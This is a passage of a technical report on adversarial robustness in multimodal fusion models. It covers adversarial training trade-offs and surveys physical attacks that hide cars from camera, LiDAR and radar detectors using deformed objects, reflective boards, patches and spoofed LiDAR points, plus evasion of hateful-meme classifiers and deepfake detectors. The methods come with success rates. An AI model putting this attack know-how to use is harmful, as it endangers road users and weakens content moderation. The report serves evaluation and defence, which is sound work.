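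The evaluator should publish the attack settings with the table: the units and norm of each budget, the step sizes, the number of steps and starts, the losses, and any gradient-free attacks. The evaluator should also report the number of examples, since it affects the margin of error. With 1,000 examples, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about three points.

In this example, altering the image at full budget reduces accuracy to 48%, while the oracle reaches 84%. A defence that always identified and ignored the altered image could therefore recover up to 36 points. An attacker who can choose which stream to alter for each example reduces accuracy to 27%, well below all three single-stream scores.

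The last three rows show whether combining streams helps under attack. When two streams are attacked, the oracle is a single-stream model, so its scores give the clean accuracies of the image-only (76%), sound-only (58%) and text-only (72%) models. Combining all three streams raises clean accuracy to 90%. But when the attacker can alter every stream at full budget, the fusion model's accuracy falls to 8% and the sound-only model's to 34%. A single summary such as Tian and Xu's relative improvement could hide this reversal.

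## Does training against one kind of attack protect against the others?

Adversarial training mainly protects a model against attacks like the ones it was trained on. In fusion models, training on attacks against one stream has sometimes made the model more vulnerable to attacks on another stream, and even on the same one. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained many versions of a camera and LiDAR detector and attacked each one.

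### The car detector experiments

Wang and colleagues compared four YOLOv4 networks (camera only, LiDAR only, early fusion and late fusion) and tested AVOD, the detector that Kim and Ghosh had trained on noise. Their test sets of driving scenes were small, with 202 frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI, so slight differences between models may be due to chance.

During training, the attacker altered the camera image, the LiDAR points or both, either across the whole input or only inside the boxes around cars. To save time, each training attack was a single FGSM step from a random start, while the test attacks used PGD. Wang and colleagues plotted most scores under attack as curves over a range of budgets, so the comparisons below mostly give the direction of a difference but not its exact size.

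Before any adversarial training, both fusion networks scored higher than the camera-only network when the attacker altered the image, and higher than the LiDAR-only network when the attacker altered the LiDAR points. Early fusion did much better than late fusion under whole-image attacks, but the two were nearly equal under the other attacks.

### Training on one sensor

Training early fusion on whole-image attacks made it less robust to image attacks, except at budgets so large that every model did very badly. Late fusion improved, but only against whole-image attacks. The same training helped the camera-only network at budgets of up to about 5 units of colour, so the early-fusion result wasn't simply due to a faulty training method.

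Training on LiDAR attacks worked better, making early fusion more robust to attacks on the whole point cloud. But when the attacker could move only the points inside car boxes, the original model did better than any of the adversarially trained ones.

Training against attacks on one sensor also tended to lower scores under attacks on the other. The drop was largest when a detector trained on whole-image attacks faced LiDAR attacks. Detectors trained on LiDAR attacks lost less under image attacks, and the late-fusion detector trained on LiDAR attacks inside car boxes lost almost nothing.

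Some of this apparent damage comes from lower accuracy on clean scenes. On Waymo, whole-image training cut the clean mean average precision of early fusion from 0.361 to 0.200. A detector that starts at 0.200 will score low under a LiDAR attack even if the attack does nothing. An evaluator could separate the two effects by also reporting what share of its clean score each model keeps under attack.

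The loss of clean precision was smaller on KITTI:

| Training attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, inside car boxes | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole point cloud | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| LiDAR, inside car boxes | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, whole inputs | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
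| Both sensors, inside car boxes | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Confining the training attacks to car boxes preserved more clean precision in every case and usually gave better robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that whole-input training makes the detector too cautious. In one example, a late-fusion detector trained this way drew a box far too large to be much use for locating the car. The one-step training attack may also be part of the cause, because a model can learn to resist single-step attacks without resisting PGD.

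Training AVOD against attacks on one sensor slightly improved its robustness to those attacks, but still reduced its robustness to attacks on the other sensor. AVOD was also more vulnerable than YOLOv4 to attacks on its LiDAR input. Wang and colleagues think this is because AVOD's input shows the points from above, which preserves each point's displacement, while YOLOv4 receives a depth map that partly smooths the changes out.

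The results also depended on what the attacker knew. Image training clearly improved early fusion's resistance to image attacks transferred from the camera-only network, but showed no such benefit against white-box attacks on the same kind of model. An evaluator who ran only transfer attacks would have concluded that the training worked.

### Training on both sensors

Training on attacks that altered both sensors at once avoided some of these problems. Early fusion became slightly more robust than the original model to whole-image and whole-LiDAR attacks. Late fusion was still less robust to image attacks than its original model, and all the jointly trained fusion networks did worse than the originals against LiDAR attacks inside car boxes. Joint training on attacks confined to car boxes almost always worked better than joint training on whole-input attacks, even when the test attack covered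 the whole input.

Every reported test alters one sensor at a time, even for the jointly trained models, so the finding that joint training helps "only slightly" applies to single-source attacks. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well joint training works against the attack used in training, or whether fusion still beats a camera-only network when the attacker can alter both sensors.

The single-sensor scores can't show whether joint training protects against an attacker who alters both sensors. Joint training may help only against that kind of attack, as the MaxSim defence did in Tian and Xu's experiments, or it may not help at all.

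### Why protection may not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh prove that resisting one type of change can make it impossible to resist another. In their example, a model predicts a label, y, that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time. Each of many weak features equals ηy plus random noise, where η is small, so the weak features are informative only in combination.

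One attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, enough to make the weak features point to the wrong label but barely move the strong one. Another can make changes that add up to at most 2, enough to flip the strong feature but hardly affect the combined weak ones. A model that relies on the strong feature resists the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists the second. Tramèr and Boneh show that every model's average error against the two is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

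This report extends the argument to input streams. Suppose the strong feature is in the camera image and the weak ones are in the LiDAR data. If y is +1 and the attacker reverses the LiDAR evidence, the camera points to +1 and the LiDAR to −1. If y is −1 and the attacker reverses the camera evidence, the model receives inputs with the same distribution. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so training can reduce errors under one attack only by increasing them under the other.

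A third stream would break the tie if the attacker could alter only one. Smaller budgets would also weaken the argument, because the attacker couldn't fully reverse the evidence in a stream. The proof therefore doesn't show that the car detector's losses were unavoidable, but it does suggest one possible cause. Training against camera attacks can push a model to rely more on LiDAR, which makes LiDAR attacks more harmful.

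Tramèr and Boneh also found a trade-off in real image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on ℓ∞ noise had 71.0% accuracy against that noise, but only 16.4% against an attacker who could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise for each image. Training on both types raised accuracy against this attacker to 61.1%. Judging by models trained on each type separately, 66.2% would have been possible without a trade-off.

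### Training on the average or the worst attack

A developer who wants protection against several attacks can combine them in two simple ways. If L_i is the model's loss on an example under attack i, the training loss can be

average: (L_1 + … + L_k) / k

worst: max(L_1, …, L_k)

With one attack per stream, the worst-case loss has the same form as Kim and Ghosh's MaxSSN and corresponds to the single-source adversary. Minimising the average loss can leave the model weak against attacks on one stream if it improves enough against attacks on the others. Minimising the worst-case loss avoids this in principle, but each example then trains the model against only one attack. Neither loss covers an attacker who alters several streams at once.

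Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared both approaches with a third, multi steepest descent. At each step of the training attack, their method tries one step of every type, returns each result to its own budget and keeps whichever gives the highest loss. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training attack | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Worst of all, for each image |
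|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst of three | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average of three | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Some protection carries over. The model trained on ℓ2 attacks kept 46.6% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, far more than the model trained on ℓ1 attacks did. The ℓ1-trained model resisted ℓ1 PGD reasonably well but failed against attacks that don't use gradients, so it had learned to resist a particular search method.

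Training on the average across attacks beat training on the worst attack here, but on handwritten digits training on the worst attack did better, with 42.1% compared with 34.9%. Multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. Maini and colleagues found the two simpler methods hard to tune and prone to favouring one type of attack over another.

Multi steepest descent wouldn't transfer directly to single-source attacks on separate streams. In one image, the budgets for different norms overlap, so an attack can switch types and keep some of its progress. An attack that switches from the sound to the video has to undo its change to the sound to remain single-source. A developer could instead run a full attack on each of the k streams and compare the results, which takes k times as much computation as attacking one.

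### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training one input can leave robustness in the other unchanged when the model processes them separately. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained the image and text encoders of CLIP independently. They then tested image classification with pixel changes of up to 2/255, and classification of news articles with one altered character. The table gives accuracy under attack for one version of CLIP, in per cent:

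| Adversarially trained encoder | Image attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| Image | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Text | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| Both | 46.0 | 63.2 |

Training either the image encoder or the text encoder didn't protect against attacks on the other input, but it didn't do much harm. In the early-fusion car detector, by contrast, data from both sensors pass through the same network, so any change to its weights affects both.

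Separate encoders can still affect each other through the features they share. When the team let the training attack turn one English word into another, accuracy on clean images fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5%, even though the image encoder hadn't changed. The model classifies images by comparing them with written class names, so distorting the text features also lowers image accuracy. Forbidding these word changes during training largely prevented the loss. As with the car boxes, a narrower training attack caused less damage elsewhere.

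Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test attacks optimised over image and text together, and they warn that such attacks might still succeed. Two encoders that each resist attacks on their own input could still be vulnerable to small shifts in both that add up.

*RobustVLA* (2025) reports a related result for random corruptions in robot control. It tests BYOVLA, which makes a robot-control model more robust to visual disturbances by finding and replacing sensitive regions of the image. BYOVLA improved performance by 22.3% with dead pixels and by 4.0% on average across visual corruptions, but by 0.0% when the corruption affected other inputs or the robot's actions. This is only indirect evidence about adversarial training, because BYOVLA edits images instead of retraining the model.

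Many tests don't measure whether protection carries over to other attacks, because they use the same attack for training and testing. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tested camouflage attacks on detectors that combine several camera views. Camouflage reduced the detection score of one, BEVFormer-base, from 0.618 to 0.191, and training on camouflaged examples restored it to 0.615. The training examples used different camera arrangements from the test, so the model hadn't just memorised the scenes. But training and testing used the same kind of camouflage, so a different physical attack might still work.

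Zhang and colleagues' audio-visual training method also alters both streams, as do the attacks in their main experiments. To reduce computation, it calculates changes for a sample of frames and reuses them across longer segments of the clip. VARMAT, from a different team also led by a Zhang, penalises sensitivity in the streams that appear most vulnerable. Neither approach alone shows that training against a joint attack gives the best protection when only one stream is altered.

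### Does fusion help or hurt before training?

Other studies seem to contradict the finding that fusion makes a detector more robust. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, simulated placing a specially shaped and coloured object on a car's roof. They counted an attack as successful if it hid the car or created a false detection elsewhere. These are the success rates on XENITH, their own driving dataset:

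| Detector | What the object was optimised to fool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 32.60% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Nothing (random object) | 9.17% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR features | 15.33% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera features | 49.59% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 49.76% |

Adding a camera to the LiDAR-only detector halved the success rate of the LiDAR attack, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. But it also gave the attacker a more fragile input to target, and attacking the camera and LiDAR together succeeded more often than attacking LiDAR on the LiDAR-only detector.

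Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of comparison. Wang and colleagues compared fusion with a camera-only network under camera attacks, where LiDAR adds evidence the attacker can't change. Tu and colleagues compared fusion with a LiDAR-only detector, which a change in colour alone can't affect. Adding a sensor can help against attacks on the original sensor and still make the whole system easier to attack.

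The model's architecture also matters. The detector that Tu and colleagues attacked projects camera features into three-dimensional space, where strong false features can overwhelm the LiDAR evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, found a similar dependence on the camera in five fusion models. Camera attacks did severe damage at moderate strengths, while radar attacks had smaller effects, partly because the models filter radar points and give less weight to doubtful ones. The study altered only one sensor at a time. Its camera and radar attacks also have no common scale, so some of the gap may come from differences in attack strength.

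Changing the attacker's budget can also reverse a conclusion about robustness. A detector that resists a change of 2 units in every pixel may fail when an attacker can choose any colour for a small patch. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) caused camera-LiDAR fusion detectors to miss objects by altering only the camera's view with such patches. LiDAR-only versions of those detectors are usually more accurate than camera-only ones, so a sensor that contributes less to clean accuracy can still let an attacker cause a failure.

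Adversarial training worked much better on the detector Tu and colleagues tested than on the YOLOv4 detector. It cut the success rate of their attack from 49.76% to 14.97% and lowered clean average precision by about half a point. But their training attack was much narrower, using a single object that had to work across many scenes and look consistent to both sensors, and they tested the trained detector on the same type of attack. They caution that the protection may not extend to unfamiliar changes.

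Adversarial training protected unevenly even against the roof object. Combined with a step that smooths noise in the image features, it cut the rate of hidden cars from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the rate of attacks that created false detections fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the detector matching image pixels with LiDAR points from the wrong object, a fault in the fusion step that adversarial training doesn't directly correct.

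## Which sensors can a physical attacker affect at once?

Yang, Lin and colleagues defend single-source tests partly because separate sensors are often not physically coupled, so an attack on one need not affect the others. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead tests attacks on both sensors at once, because a car's camera and LiDAR observe the same road. If an attacker changes the shape of an object on it, both sensors record the change.

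The right attacker to simulate depends on whether the attack acts on a sensor or on the scene in front of it. Smearing dirt on a camera lens doesn't affect the LiDAR, but leaving a misshapen object in the road may affect every sensor that observes it.

The difference matters because fusion can work as a defence only if at least one sensor is still right. Cao and colleagues tried to violate that condition by hiding an object from all the sensors at once.

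### How one object links the changes

In a shared-object attack, one altered object changes what several sensors record. Let o be the altered object and o₀ the ordinary object (or empty space) it replaces. If R_i describes how sensor i records the scene, the change in stream i is

δ_i(o) = R_i(o) − R_i(o₀)

and the attacker's feasible set is

S_shared = { (δ_1(o), …, δ_k(o)) : o in O }

where O contains every object the attacker could make and place without arousing suspicion. A point cloud can gain or lose points, so for LiDAR the minus sign stands for a list of changes instead of ordinary subtraction. The attacker chooses o once, and that choice determines the changes in all the streams together.

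An attacker who deforms a physical object is neither budget-split nor all-source. Suppose deforming a traffic cone as far as possible uses 60% of the camera budget and 100% of the LiDAR budget, and deforming it half as far uses 30% and 50%. The full deformation isn't a budget-split attack, because the fractions sum to 1.6, which is more than 1. But the attacker can't use 100% of both budgets or alter the camera image alone. Even at 60% and 100%, the attacker can only cause perturbations that a real cone could produce, while an all-source adversary can set every pixel and every LiDAR point separately.

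A model that resists every all-source attack also resists every shared-object attack, provided that no object in O changes any stream by more than that stream's budget. A model can resist every shared-object attack and still fail against an all-source attack, because the all-source attack may use a combination of changes that no object could produce. Wang and colleagues imitated altered cars with attacks confined to the boxes around cars, and such attacks include many of these combinations.

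A board in front of a car replaces some pixels completely, which a per-pixel limit of 8/255 doesn't allow. A good score against all-source PGD at the usual budgets is therefore weak evidence that a detector would resist the board.

An evaluator can avoid the exchange-rate problem by limiting how much the object changes instead of how much each stream changes. If the attacker may move each point on the object's surface by up to 2 centimetres, geometry determines how much the image and the point cloud change, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many units of colour equal 0.3 metres.

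The attacker also has to use the same object at many distances and angles as the car approaches. An all-source test that computes a new perturbation for every frame allows more freedom than a physical attacker has.

### Hiding an object from camera and LiDAR

Cao and colleagues started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car. Their optimisation program moved the points on each surface by up to 2 centimetres in each dimension, without changing the colours. It simulated what a camera and a LiDAR would record, and lowered the detection confidence for both sensors. The program averaged its results over random positions and rotations to make the attack less dependent on one viewpoint.

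The attack targeted detectors from versions of Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, that were available in 2021. Both systems run separate camera and LiDAR networks and combine the results with fixed rules. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have recovered it. In 100 KITTI scenes, with the object 7 metres ahead, the attack hid the cone and the bench every time and the toy car 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the networks.

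A smaller limit weakened the attack. On the newest pair of Apollo networks, the cone escaped detection in 93% of scenes with a 1-centimetre limit and in 76% with a half-centimetre limit. Random changes of about the same average size as the original attack hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect came from the optimisation.

The physical evidence is more limited. The team lost access to its test vehicle during the project, so it tested both sensors together only on a model road, with a printed cone at 1:6.67 scale. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas the combined system detected an ordinary cone at 19. Because there were so few positions, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is wide, from about 70% to 97%. All the positions were in one small area, equivalent to roughly 3 to 3.5 metres from a real car. In an earlier full-size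 test with LiDAR alone, the detector found an altered 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary one in 84 of 99.

Tu and colleagues' roof object succeeded about half the time. Their attacker's task was harder in one respect, because a single object had to work across different scenes, while Cao and colleagues optimised an object for a particular road scene.

These success rates aren't directly comparable, because the two teams attacked different detectors and defined success differently. But an attacker who can make a new object for each scene has more options than one who must choose an object in advance. An evaluator should specify which kind of attacker the test allows.

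### Adding radar

Autonomous vehicles often carry radar too, and neither of these attacks targets it. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on all three sensors. The attack uses small boards with a metal surface and a printed colour pattern to hide a car from a vehicle approaching from behind. The metal reflects radar waves away from the receiver, the boards add or block LiDAR points, and the pattern misleads the camera network.

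The team tested the attack on a road with a sensor-equipped Lincoln and a target car, at distances from 30 down to 5 metres. Two drones held two boards with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each sensor's network detected the target:

| | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (343 frames) | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Two boards (351 frames) | 4 | 7 | 0 |

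At least one network detected the car in 10% of the attacked frames. The largest possible figure was 11%, so the LiDAR and camera networks mostly detected it in different frames. The boards hid the car in every frame beyond 15 metres, but at least one network detected it in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

This full-size road test covers all three sensors, so it is stronger physical evidence than the miniature test of the cone. But it covers only two scenes, at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour. The attacker knew the whole fusion system and prepared the boards in advance, using data from the chosen scene or simulations of it. The camera and LiDAR networks, YOLOv3 and PointPillars, were several years old by 2024.

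The boards also give the attacker more independent control over each sensor than a reshaped cone does. In simulations, a board's location strongly affected all three sensors, its orientation mainly affected radar, and its colour affected only the camera. An attacker could choose a location that works against every sensor, then adjust the orientation and colour with little effect on LiDAR. This makes the shared-object attack more like an all-source attack, although the attacker must still make every change through the same boards.

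The attack almost always failed unless the boards were placed carefully. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the optimised boards hid the target 94% of the time, while boards in random locations hid it 1% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that uses a printed object on a car's roof. It reduced the camera's detection rate to 1% and LiDAR's to 51%, but radar still detected the car every time. The team counted the attack as a complete failure because their scoring rule treats a car as detected if any sensor finds it. A system that gives radar little weight might still miss the car, so this result doesn't show that adding radar always stops the attack.

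Separate devices for each sensor would be much harder to use together. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier radar attacks needed synchronisation to less than a nanosecond, or a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance from the radar. An attacker would have to maintain that timing or position while also misleading the camera and LiDAR of a moving car. This supports the claim that attacks tend to come one at a time, but only for attacks that need separate devices. The boards need no synchronisation with the sensors because they only reflect light and radio waves.

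The drones have to hold their positions for a few seconds. To remove this requirement, the team tested boards disguised as a roof sign and an advertisement on the target car. With these boards in place, LiDAR detected the car in 6% of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and radar in none.

### When one sensor is enough

A flat poster changes a camera image but hardly changes a LiDAR scan. In the notation above, its δ for LiDAR is close to zero, so the shared-object attack becomes a single-source attack. Such an attack can hide an object even from a model that relies mainly on LiDAR.

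In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested digital attacks on AVOD, the detector that Kim and Ghosh trained to resist noise. When they paired the image from one scene with the LiDAR data from another, 91% of possible detections still matched the LiDAR scene. Yet altering only the image hid 94.17% of vehicles. A single patch designed to work on any vehicle hid 64.03%, while patches of random noise hid none.

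The same experiments tested whether MaxSSN, Kim and Ghosh's training against noise in one sensor, also protects against deliberate attacks. It helped a little, reducing the success rate of the hiding attack from 94% to 87%, or to 80% with their learned fusion layer. Adversarial training reduced it to 63%. The attacks in all these tests were white-box changes to digital images, so a physical attacker might succeed less often.

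*Fusion is Not Enough* makes the camera attack more practical by using printed patches, which it argues are cheaper than the laser equipment or industrial 3D printers that other attacks on fusion need. The attack first identifies which parts of the image most affect a model. Some models are sensitive mainly around the objects, so the patch has to be on the target. Others are also sensitive to the background, so a patch on the road can hide nearby cars and pedestrians.

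Across the tested models, which included six camera-LiDAR fusion models, a patch on the target reduced its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. For two models that were also sensitive to the background, patches in the scene reduced mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. These figures come from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by real vehicles, and the team also ran simulated and physical tests. One ordinary road patch disrupted one fusion model but not another, so the harm from the same physical access can depend on the model.

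An attacker can also attack a fusion model through LiDAR alone. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) presents the frustum attack, which adds tens of false LiDAR points in line with a real object. The frustum is the wedge of space covered by one box in the camera image. A single image gives an object's direction much more precisely than its distance, so false points at the wrong distance can still be consistent with the image. The attack needs no knowledge of the perception algorithm and compromised five fusion models that combine sensor data at different stages.

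The frustum attack can get past a consistency check by altering only the LiDAR data, because the attacker chooses a false location that already fits the clean image. Under the sensor-removal rule in the budget-splitting example, an attacker had to alter two scores to make them agree. A check that compares only directions would miss the frustum attack, but one that also uses the image to estimate distance might catch it.

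In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added false points above a car to hide it from MVX-Net, a fusion model that attaches image features to LiDAR points. They kept each point on one of the sensor's laser beams, with at most one point per beam. This rules out many impossible point clouds that an ordinary distance budget allows.

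In tests on 100 KITTI cars, 20 added points hid the car 39% of the time and 200 points hid it 99% of the time. Distant cars were easier to hide than near ones, which the researchers attribute to near cars having more genuine points. Cars directly ahead were easier to hide than cars off to the side. The team simulated the attack rather than firing a laser at a sensor, so the results depend on the assumption that an attacker can reliably add more than 200 points within a 10-degree range.

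### Acting on the sensor or on the scene

The camera and radar attacks in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* fit the single-source adversary well. The October 2026 study simulates eight camera attacks, including blur from a dirty lens, motion blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, and distortion from an extra lens. None of these would directly alter a radar signal. Because the study alters one sensor at a time, its results apply to attacks on a single device but don't cover attacks that use an object both sensors observe.

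Its finding that camera attacks do more damage may not extend to other camera-radar models. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor affected seven fusion systems by changing the colour, location and orientation of their boards separately. These are the shares for the three systems that combine only camera and radar:

| Fusion system | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| CRFNet | 0.77 | 0.23 |
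| LFusion | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Two of the three responded more to radar. The studies used different models and attacks, so this doesn't contradict the 2026 results. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that the camera is the weaker sensor.

The distinction between attacking a sensor and attacking the scene isn't always clear. For example, laser light aimed at a LiDAR may also enter a camera. Cao and colleagues note that lasers can affect cameras, although they knew of no study that had used this to fool a driving system's camera network. An evaluator should therefore check how a device affects nearby sensors before assuming they are unaffected.

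Published work covers single-sensor attacks far better than coordinated ones. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. They identified 20 attack methods and found that most studies attacked one sensor, while only a few targeted fusion. The studies did little real-world testing and tended to evaluate attacks over short periods. *Safety in Embodied AI* also lists the fragility of multimodal perception fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

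These counts describe what researchers have studied, not how often attackers could reach several sensors. For example, Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated an infrared laser attack together with LiDAR spoofing. Their simulation, like the one in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, created matching false evidence digitally, so it can't show that someone could aim and time two devices well enough to produce that evidence in a moving car.

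The attacks differ as much in what they require as in which sensors they reach. This table includes a study by Wong and colleagues, which tests complete driving systems:

| Attack | Equipment | Place and distance | Timing | Knowledge | Matching attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 3D printer | On the road; 5–35 m in simulation | Prepared in advance | Full model, data from the road | Shared-object |
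| Tu and colleagues | 3D-printed, coloured object | On the target's roof | Prepared in advance | Model gradients | Shared-object |
| Zhu and colleagues | Boards, with drones or car mounts | Near or on the target; 5–30 m | Drones hold position for seconds; mounted boards stay in place | Full model, data from the scene | Shared-object |
| *Fusion is Not Enough* | Printed patch | On the target or nearby background | Prepared in advance | Model gradients | Single-source (camera) |
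| Frustum attack | Laser transmitter and light detector | False points in line with a real object | Active during the drive | None of the model | Single-source (LiDAR) |
| Yang, Ji and colleagues | Laser transmitter (assumed) | Hidden by the road; target 5–45 m from the LiDAR | Active during the drive | Full model | Single-source (LiDAR) |
| Camera-radar study | Varies, such as an extra lens or a sound source | At one sensor | Varies | None of the model | Single-source |
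| Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* | Printed patch | On a road, sign or building | Prepared in advance, then fixed | Camera model only | Single-source (camera) |

Attacking several sensors with one shared object doesn't always require more equipment than attacking a single sensor. For example, the boards used by Zhu and colleagues need no laser, while both LiDAR attacks do. An evaluator therefore can't rule out an attack on several sensors by assuming that it needs more equipment.

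### Does a misled model mislead the vehicle?

A detector's mistake becomes dangerous only if the rest of the driving system acts on it. Wong and colleagues tested this in November 2025 in CARLA, a driving simulator, by placing patches in the scene to make three complete driving agents stop or leave their lane. The attacker knew the model that processes camera images but couldn't alter GPS or LiDAR readings or any other part of the agent.

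Stopping attacks often worked across agents, but steering attacks needed more customisation. Some patches misled the model without making the car follow the wrong path. One reason was the PID controller, a module that converts the planned path into steering and speed commands. Another was a set of rules based on GPS. Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, steer towards the next GPS target if the planned path points too far away from it.

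None of the three agents used LiDAR, so the experiment did not test camera-LiDAR fusion. It does show that a clean input can limit an attack even when the main perception model never receives that input. An evaluator who scores only the model's predictions would count some harmless errors as successful attacks.

Other modules can also make an attack more effective. Driving systems often ignore an object until they have detected it several times within a short period, so that false alarms don't cause needless braking. Zhu and colleagues point out that their target, which reappeared in only a few frames, might therefore not be detected often enough for the system to respond to it. When they fed the detection results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated car hit the target in both scenes. Without the attack, it stopped 8 metres away.

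Cao and colleagues also ran a complete simulation of Apollo, in which the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none. These results may not hold for vehicles with a separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors. Cao and colleagues argue that such brakes sometimes fail, but they didn't include one when designing the attack.

A roadside object normally can't change a GPS reading. An attacker would need to interfere with the satellite signal or tamper with data inside the vehicle to change GPS as well. A realistic test of a roadside object should therefore alter the input to every sensor that observes it, leave GPS clean, and measure what the vehicle does.

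## Which inputs can an attacker with digital access change?

Someone with digital access changes files or messages instead of objects, and the route those files take into the model determines which input streams the attacker controls. If A is the set of streams that pass through the attacker's hands, the feasible set is

S_A = { δ : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε_i for every i in A, and δ_j = 0 for every other j }

This is the all-source adversary restricted to A. If A contains only one stream, the attacker is weaker than the single-source adversary, who can pick a different stream for each example. The formula assumes that the attacker has to stay close to an original input, which is false for several kinds of digital access.

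### Posting a captioned image

Someone who posts a meme chooses both the picture and the words. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) tested how such a person could attack six models that label memes as hateful or not. The models were right on only 59% to 63% of unaltered memes, so the attack success rates below count only memes that a model had originally labelled correctly.

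The attackers differ in what they know. These are the results when they change only the picture:

| What the attacker has | Method | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | PGD on the model itself | 98% or 24%, depending on the model type |
| The training data | PGD on a similar model trained by the attacker | 44% |
| The public object detector inside the model | Give the picture the features of a different one | 45% |
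| Other public image classifiers | PGD on five of them together | 12–17% |
| Nothing | Random noise | 5–8% |

The attack on the object detector needs no access to the meme classifier. The dataset contains pairs of memes with the same words, where one picture makes the message hateful and the other makes it harmless. The attacker alters the hateful picture until the detector produces nearly the same features for it as for the harmless one.

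Against models that use this detector, the attacker with the full model flipped 24% of labels, fewer than the attacker who had the detector alone. More knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the full-access search must have missed attacks. Evtimov and colleagues explain that a step in the detector blocks gradients, and call the 24% a lower bound. The two attackers were also tested on different sets of memes.

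The text attacks added emojis and typos, split words, or swapped letters for unusual characters. Edits guided by a similar model flipped 16% to 19% of labels, compared with 9% to 15% for random edits within the same limit.

To attack both streams, the team combined the altered image with the separately altered text. An attacker with access only to the training data flipped 73% of labels on a model that concatenates features and 67% on an early-fusion model. The paper compares the 73% with averages of 45% for image attacks and 30% for text attacks. This exaggerates the benefit of attacking a second stream, because 73% is the result for the most vulnerable model alone. But all six models did worse under the combined attack than under attacks on one stream.

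*HateProof* (2023) extended this work with nine attacks that imitate changes people make by hand. The attacks lowered macro-F1, which averages detection quality over the hateful and harmless classes, by at most 10%. This drop can't be converted into a share of flipped labels, so it doesn't show that hand-made changes are weaker.

### Uploading a fake video

The maker of a fake video controls both the sound and the picture, but many detectors check only one of them. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) gives the usual reasoning: a face swap leaves the original sound intact, and a cloned voice over real footage leaves the picture intact, so the two streams carry different traces.

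An attacker who controls both the audio and the video can remove some of the mismatch between them. For example, retalking software redraws the mouth to fit new speech. According to *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026), detectors that check only coarse alignment can lose sensitivity once such software has matched the lip movements to the speech.

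*MVAD* (2025), a benchmark of generated video with sound, measured how much detectors depend on which streams are fake. No detector trained on clips with two fake streams reached 63% accuracy on clips with one. Added noise cut the F1 score of the AVFF detector to 2.35% when both streams were fake, but when one was real, AVFF was the most robust detector tested and kept at least 75.5% accuracy under every ordinary distortion.

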